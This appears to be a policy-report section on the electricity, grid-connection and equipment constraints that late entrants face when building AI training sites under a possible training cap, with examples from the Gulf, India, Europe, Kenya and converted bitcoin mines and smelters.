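In 2026, Iran retaliated against American-operated data centers in the region during its war with the United States. It also threatened Stargate UAE. The Baker Institute (2026), a research center at Rice University in Texas, still expects the Gulf to remain prominent in AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested two scenarios for the UAE:

| Scenario | Delay | Extra construction cost | Yearly war insurance | Value compared with an American site |
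|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% of the investment | 1.7% lower |
| Long war | 1 year | 20% | 1% of the investment | 7.8% lower |

The extra construction cost excludes computing equipment, and the insurance rates may be too low. One estimate made after the fighting began put the price at $5 million for $100 million of coverage, or 5%. A 40-megawatt site and its chips would cost about $1.4 billion, so full coverage at that rate would cost about $70 million a year, nearly as much as a training run of 10^26 FLOP. At a 1% rate, it would cost about $14 million a year.

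A state could accept the risk of losing the site and act as its own insurer. It could also regularly copy the partly trained model to another country, which would cost less than protecting the buildings. An attack would then destroy the hardware but not months of training. A 1-megawatt site would be easier to hide or move than a campus visible from space.

### India, South Korea and Europe

Data centers are cheap to build in India but slow to connect to the grid. Interstate power lines typically take 30 to 36 months to complete, and land disputes can add years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that getting grid power to a 100-megawatt site takes 39 months. If Indian projects took a year less, India would rise from fifth to second in their ranking of ten countries.

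Their most striking case is the company Colt, which took six years to open a 100-megawatt data center in Mumbai, while OpenAI started the first 147 megawatts of its Abilene site in 13 months. But Colt's six years include buying the land, which the Carnegie estimates leave out. Counted as in the Carnegie estimates, Colt's projects in Mumbai and Chennai took about three and a half years.

South Korea has money and its own memory-chip industry, but more than half of its recent grid upgrades have run late. A major transmission line to the Seoul region is eight years behind its original 2019 completion date. A Korean developer that needs 400 megawatts near Seoul may have to wait for lines like this one, however much it is willing to pay.

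In Europe, power is hardest to get in the cities that already have the most data centers. Developers in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin wait seven to ten years on average for a grid connection, according to the IEA's *Overcoming energy constraints is key to delivering on Europe's data centre goals* (2025). Euronews (2026) cites a report that puts the longest waits at 13 years. The same report describes a de facto moratorium in Dublin until 2028 and effective bans on new connections in the Netherlands and Frankfurt until at least 2030.

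Data centers can take a large share of a small country's electricity. In Ireland, their share rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024.

Getting power is much easier in other parts of Europe. France has identified four sites near power stations that could get a grid connection almost immediately. Finland handles several permits at once and has plenty of wind power, though its transmission lines can also be a bottleneck. A European government that wants one training run could use such a site, unlike a company that needs to be close to customers in Frankfurt.

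High electricity prices may have deterred at least one rich company. According to the report that Euronews cites, OpenAI put investments in Britain and Norway on hold because of electricity costs. That explanation is plausible for Britain, where industry pays about three times the American price for power, but less convincing for Norway, where electricity is cheap by European standards.

### Small and unreliable grids

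The size of the run matters most in countries with little generating capacity. The table compares the three loads with peak demand in two large power systems and two smaller ones. The peaks for Bangladesh and Kenya are approximate.

| Power system | Peak demand | 1 MW | 40 MW | 400 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 85 GW | 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| United Kingdom | 45 GW | 0.002% | 0.09% | 0.9% |
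| Bangladesh | 17 GW | 0.006% | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Kenya | 2.4 GW | 0.04% | 1.7% | 17% |

*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) examines a national cluster of 1,024 GPUs for countries like these. The computers need 1.31 megawatts, and the whole site needs about 2.35 megawatts in a hot climate, with a PUE of 1.8. The power per chip matches the maximum rating of H100 servers, and 1,024 H100s would finish the reference run in 28 days.

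The study describes this as a significant load for a weak grid. At only about 0.1% of Kenya's peak demand, it is unlikely to strain the national supply, but it could overload a local line. The stronger objection is that it may be unfair, since half of all people in Africa lack reliable electricity and a hospital or a village could use the same megawatts. Bangladesh's national AI policy calls for the government to buy GPUs centrally but doesn't specify how the grid will power them.

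Outages are a smaller problem for training than for most uses of computers. Kenya had three nationwide blackouts between August and December 2023, and a grid failure in October 2022 left most of Bangladesh without power for hours. A developer that saves its progress often would lose about a day to each blackout. Daily power cuts would cause longer delays. If the grid failed for four hours every day, a 100-day run would take 120 days. The developer could also buy diesel generators, which cost more per kilowatt-hour than grid power but little compared with the chips.

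A 400-megawatt run could destabilize a small grid even if the grid had enough power plants. An AI data center's load can repeatedly swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. At a 400-megawatt site, that would be over 200 megawatts, or more than 8% of Kenya's peak demand. Batteries can smooth the swings, but they can't make up for a shortage of generation. A country with a grid the size of Kenya's would need to build new power plants for such a run or train abroad.

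### Sites that already have a connection

An entrant can avoid the queue by taking over an industrial site that already uses a lot of power. In Rockdale, Texas, bitcoin miners moved in beside a closed Alcoa aluminum smelter to use its grid connection. Some miners have since turned to AI. Galaxy Digital has been converting its Helios mine in West Texas into a data center for the cloud company CoreWeave.

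A bitcoin mine's computers can't train AI models because their chips perform only one kind of calculation. The buildings are often simple sheds with fans and may lack fast network connections. The valuable parts are the substation, the transformers and the right to draw power. The new owner still has to build most of the data center but doesn't have to wait years for a grid connection.

Some poorer countries have this option too. Bhutan, Ethiopia and Paraguay all have bitcoin mines that run on hydropower. A government in one of these countries could offer a miner's power to an AI developer, or refuse to renew the miner's contract and use the power itself. A 40-megawatt mine would supply enough power for a 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP.

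Aluminum smelters are larger. A third of the power that Saudi Arabia's Maaden smelter uses would supply a training run of 10^27 FLOP. Making a tonne of aluminum takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so a 100-day run would displace around 70,000 tonnes, worth about $210 million at $3,000 a tonne. The smelter would lose less than that in profit because it would buy fewer raw materials. A state that can spend over $900 million on the run can afford this.

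But the owner can't switch a smelter off for a few hours whenever the chips need power. The molten metal starts to solidify within hours, and restarting a production line can take months. A government would have to close one line for the whole training run or use a smelter that has already shut down.

A state that already has a suitable building, a large power connection and chips in storage would give treaty inspectors less warning than the Carnegie averages suggest. It might move almost as fast as xAI, which built its first Memphis data center inside a former factory in 122 days.

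### Rivals for turbines and transformers

Late entrants without such a site have to buy equipment that the leading AI companies also want. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. McKinsey reports that delivery times for generators, chillers, transformers and switchgear have more than doubled since 2019 and exceed three years in some cases.

An incumbent would usually outbid a late entrant. In the Carnegie model, a year's delay costs the owner of a commercial site about $5.4 million per megawatt, more than twice the price of the turbines to power it. A cloud company could therefore pay another buyer several times the normal price for an early delivery and still lose less than it would by waiting. A state that wants one model for its own use has no comparable revenue to spend.

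The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site gas plant needs 30–70% more capacity than the data center draws. A 40-megawatt site would need 52 to 68 megawatts of generators, which would cost $130–170 million at recent turbine prices. A 400-megawatt site would need ten times as much.

Small buyers face much less competition. A 1-megawatt site can manage with ordinary generators and a local transformer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that turbines of about 50 megawatts and above take two to three years or more to arrive, while smaller ones take less time. Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, arrive in only three to four months but cost more. A 40-megawatt entrant could combine several small units and avoid the longest queue.

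A late entrant could also apply for a smaller grid connection. *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a method for finding the smallest connection that can support a given site. The developer sets a budget for solar panels and batteries, and the method finds the best mix. A site needs less battery capacity if its computing work is flexible, such as a training run without a deadline.

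Governments can make the competition more or less equal. *The U.S. Interconnection Queue System* (2026) warns that fast lanes for large loads take engineers away from the ordinary queue, so applicants there may wait longer. The US government could also use the Defense Production Act to give chosen customers priority for scarce parts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise against this. If it happened, foreign buyers would probably be among the first to lose their places in line for parts.

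### Queues under a cap

A training cap might reduce this competition. If no company could train a larger model, the leading developers would have less reason to build gigawatt sites, and they might cancel some of their turbine orders and requests for grid connections. Late entrants could then take their places in the queues.

The connection queues are full of data centers. In Texas, requests from large customers grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 gigawatts in January 2026, according to the IEA (2026). The state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts. In Britain, 140 proposed data centers would need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the national peak, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Many of these projects will never go ahead.

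Demand for running existing models could soon fill the gap. The IEA finds that AI's energy use has shifted decisively from training to inference. A request to an agent or reasoning model can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer, and companies can expand these services without training a larger model.

By a rough calculation, the relief from a cap that ended all final training runs might last one to two years. If those runs use a third of AI's electricity, as Epoch AI estimated in 2025, the remaining uses would have to grow by half to replace them. AI-focused data centers increased their electricity use by 50% in 2025, and at that pace the relief would last one year. The IEA expects their use to triple by 2030, or grow about 25% a year, and at that rate the relief would last just under two years. If the cap also ended experiments, which used another third,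 the relief would last about three to five years.

These estimates assume that inference keeps growing without better models to attract new users, which is uncertain. Investors might also lose confidence and stop funding new sites. But supply already limits how many data centers companies can build. Despite much higher investment, IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) kept its forecast for 2030 close to the previous year's because of shortages of equipment and chips. Companies now waiting would quickly use much of whatever a cap released.

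The benefit of a cap would also vary by country. According to the IEA, data centers account for almost half of the expected growth in electricity demand in the United States to 2030, and for more than half in Japan. In the European Union, their share is about 10%, because electric cars, heating and industry also need more power. A cap could noticeably shorten the queue for grid connections in the United States but would help a late entrant in the Netherlands less.

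Canceling on-site gas plants at data centers would free only a small part of turbine makers' backlog. The IEA expects data centers to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation by 2030. The three largest manufacturers have orders and reservations for about 220 gigawatts, so canceling all the on-site plants would free at most about an eighth of that. Utilities also buy turbines to supply data centers through the grid, and canceling those orders too would free more.

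Which late entrants can get the power also depends on the design of the cap. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would stop little construction at first, because companies would still want large sites for experiments, inference and several permitted runs at once. Larsen and Dean's proposal would move computing from research to other uses, so the same chips would keep drawing the same power. The Senate's moratorium would free far more equipment, but American late entrants couldn't use it, and buyers abroad would benefit most.
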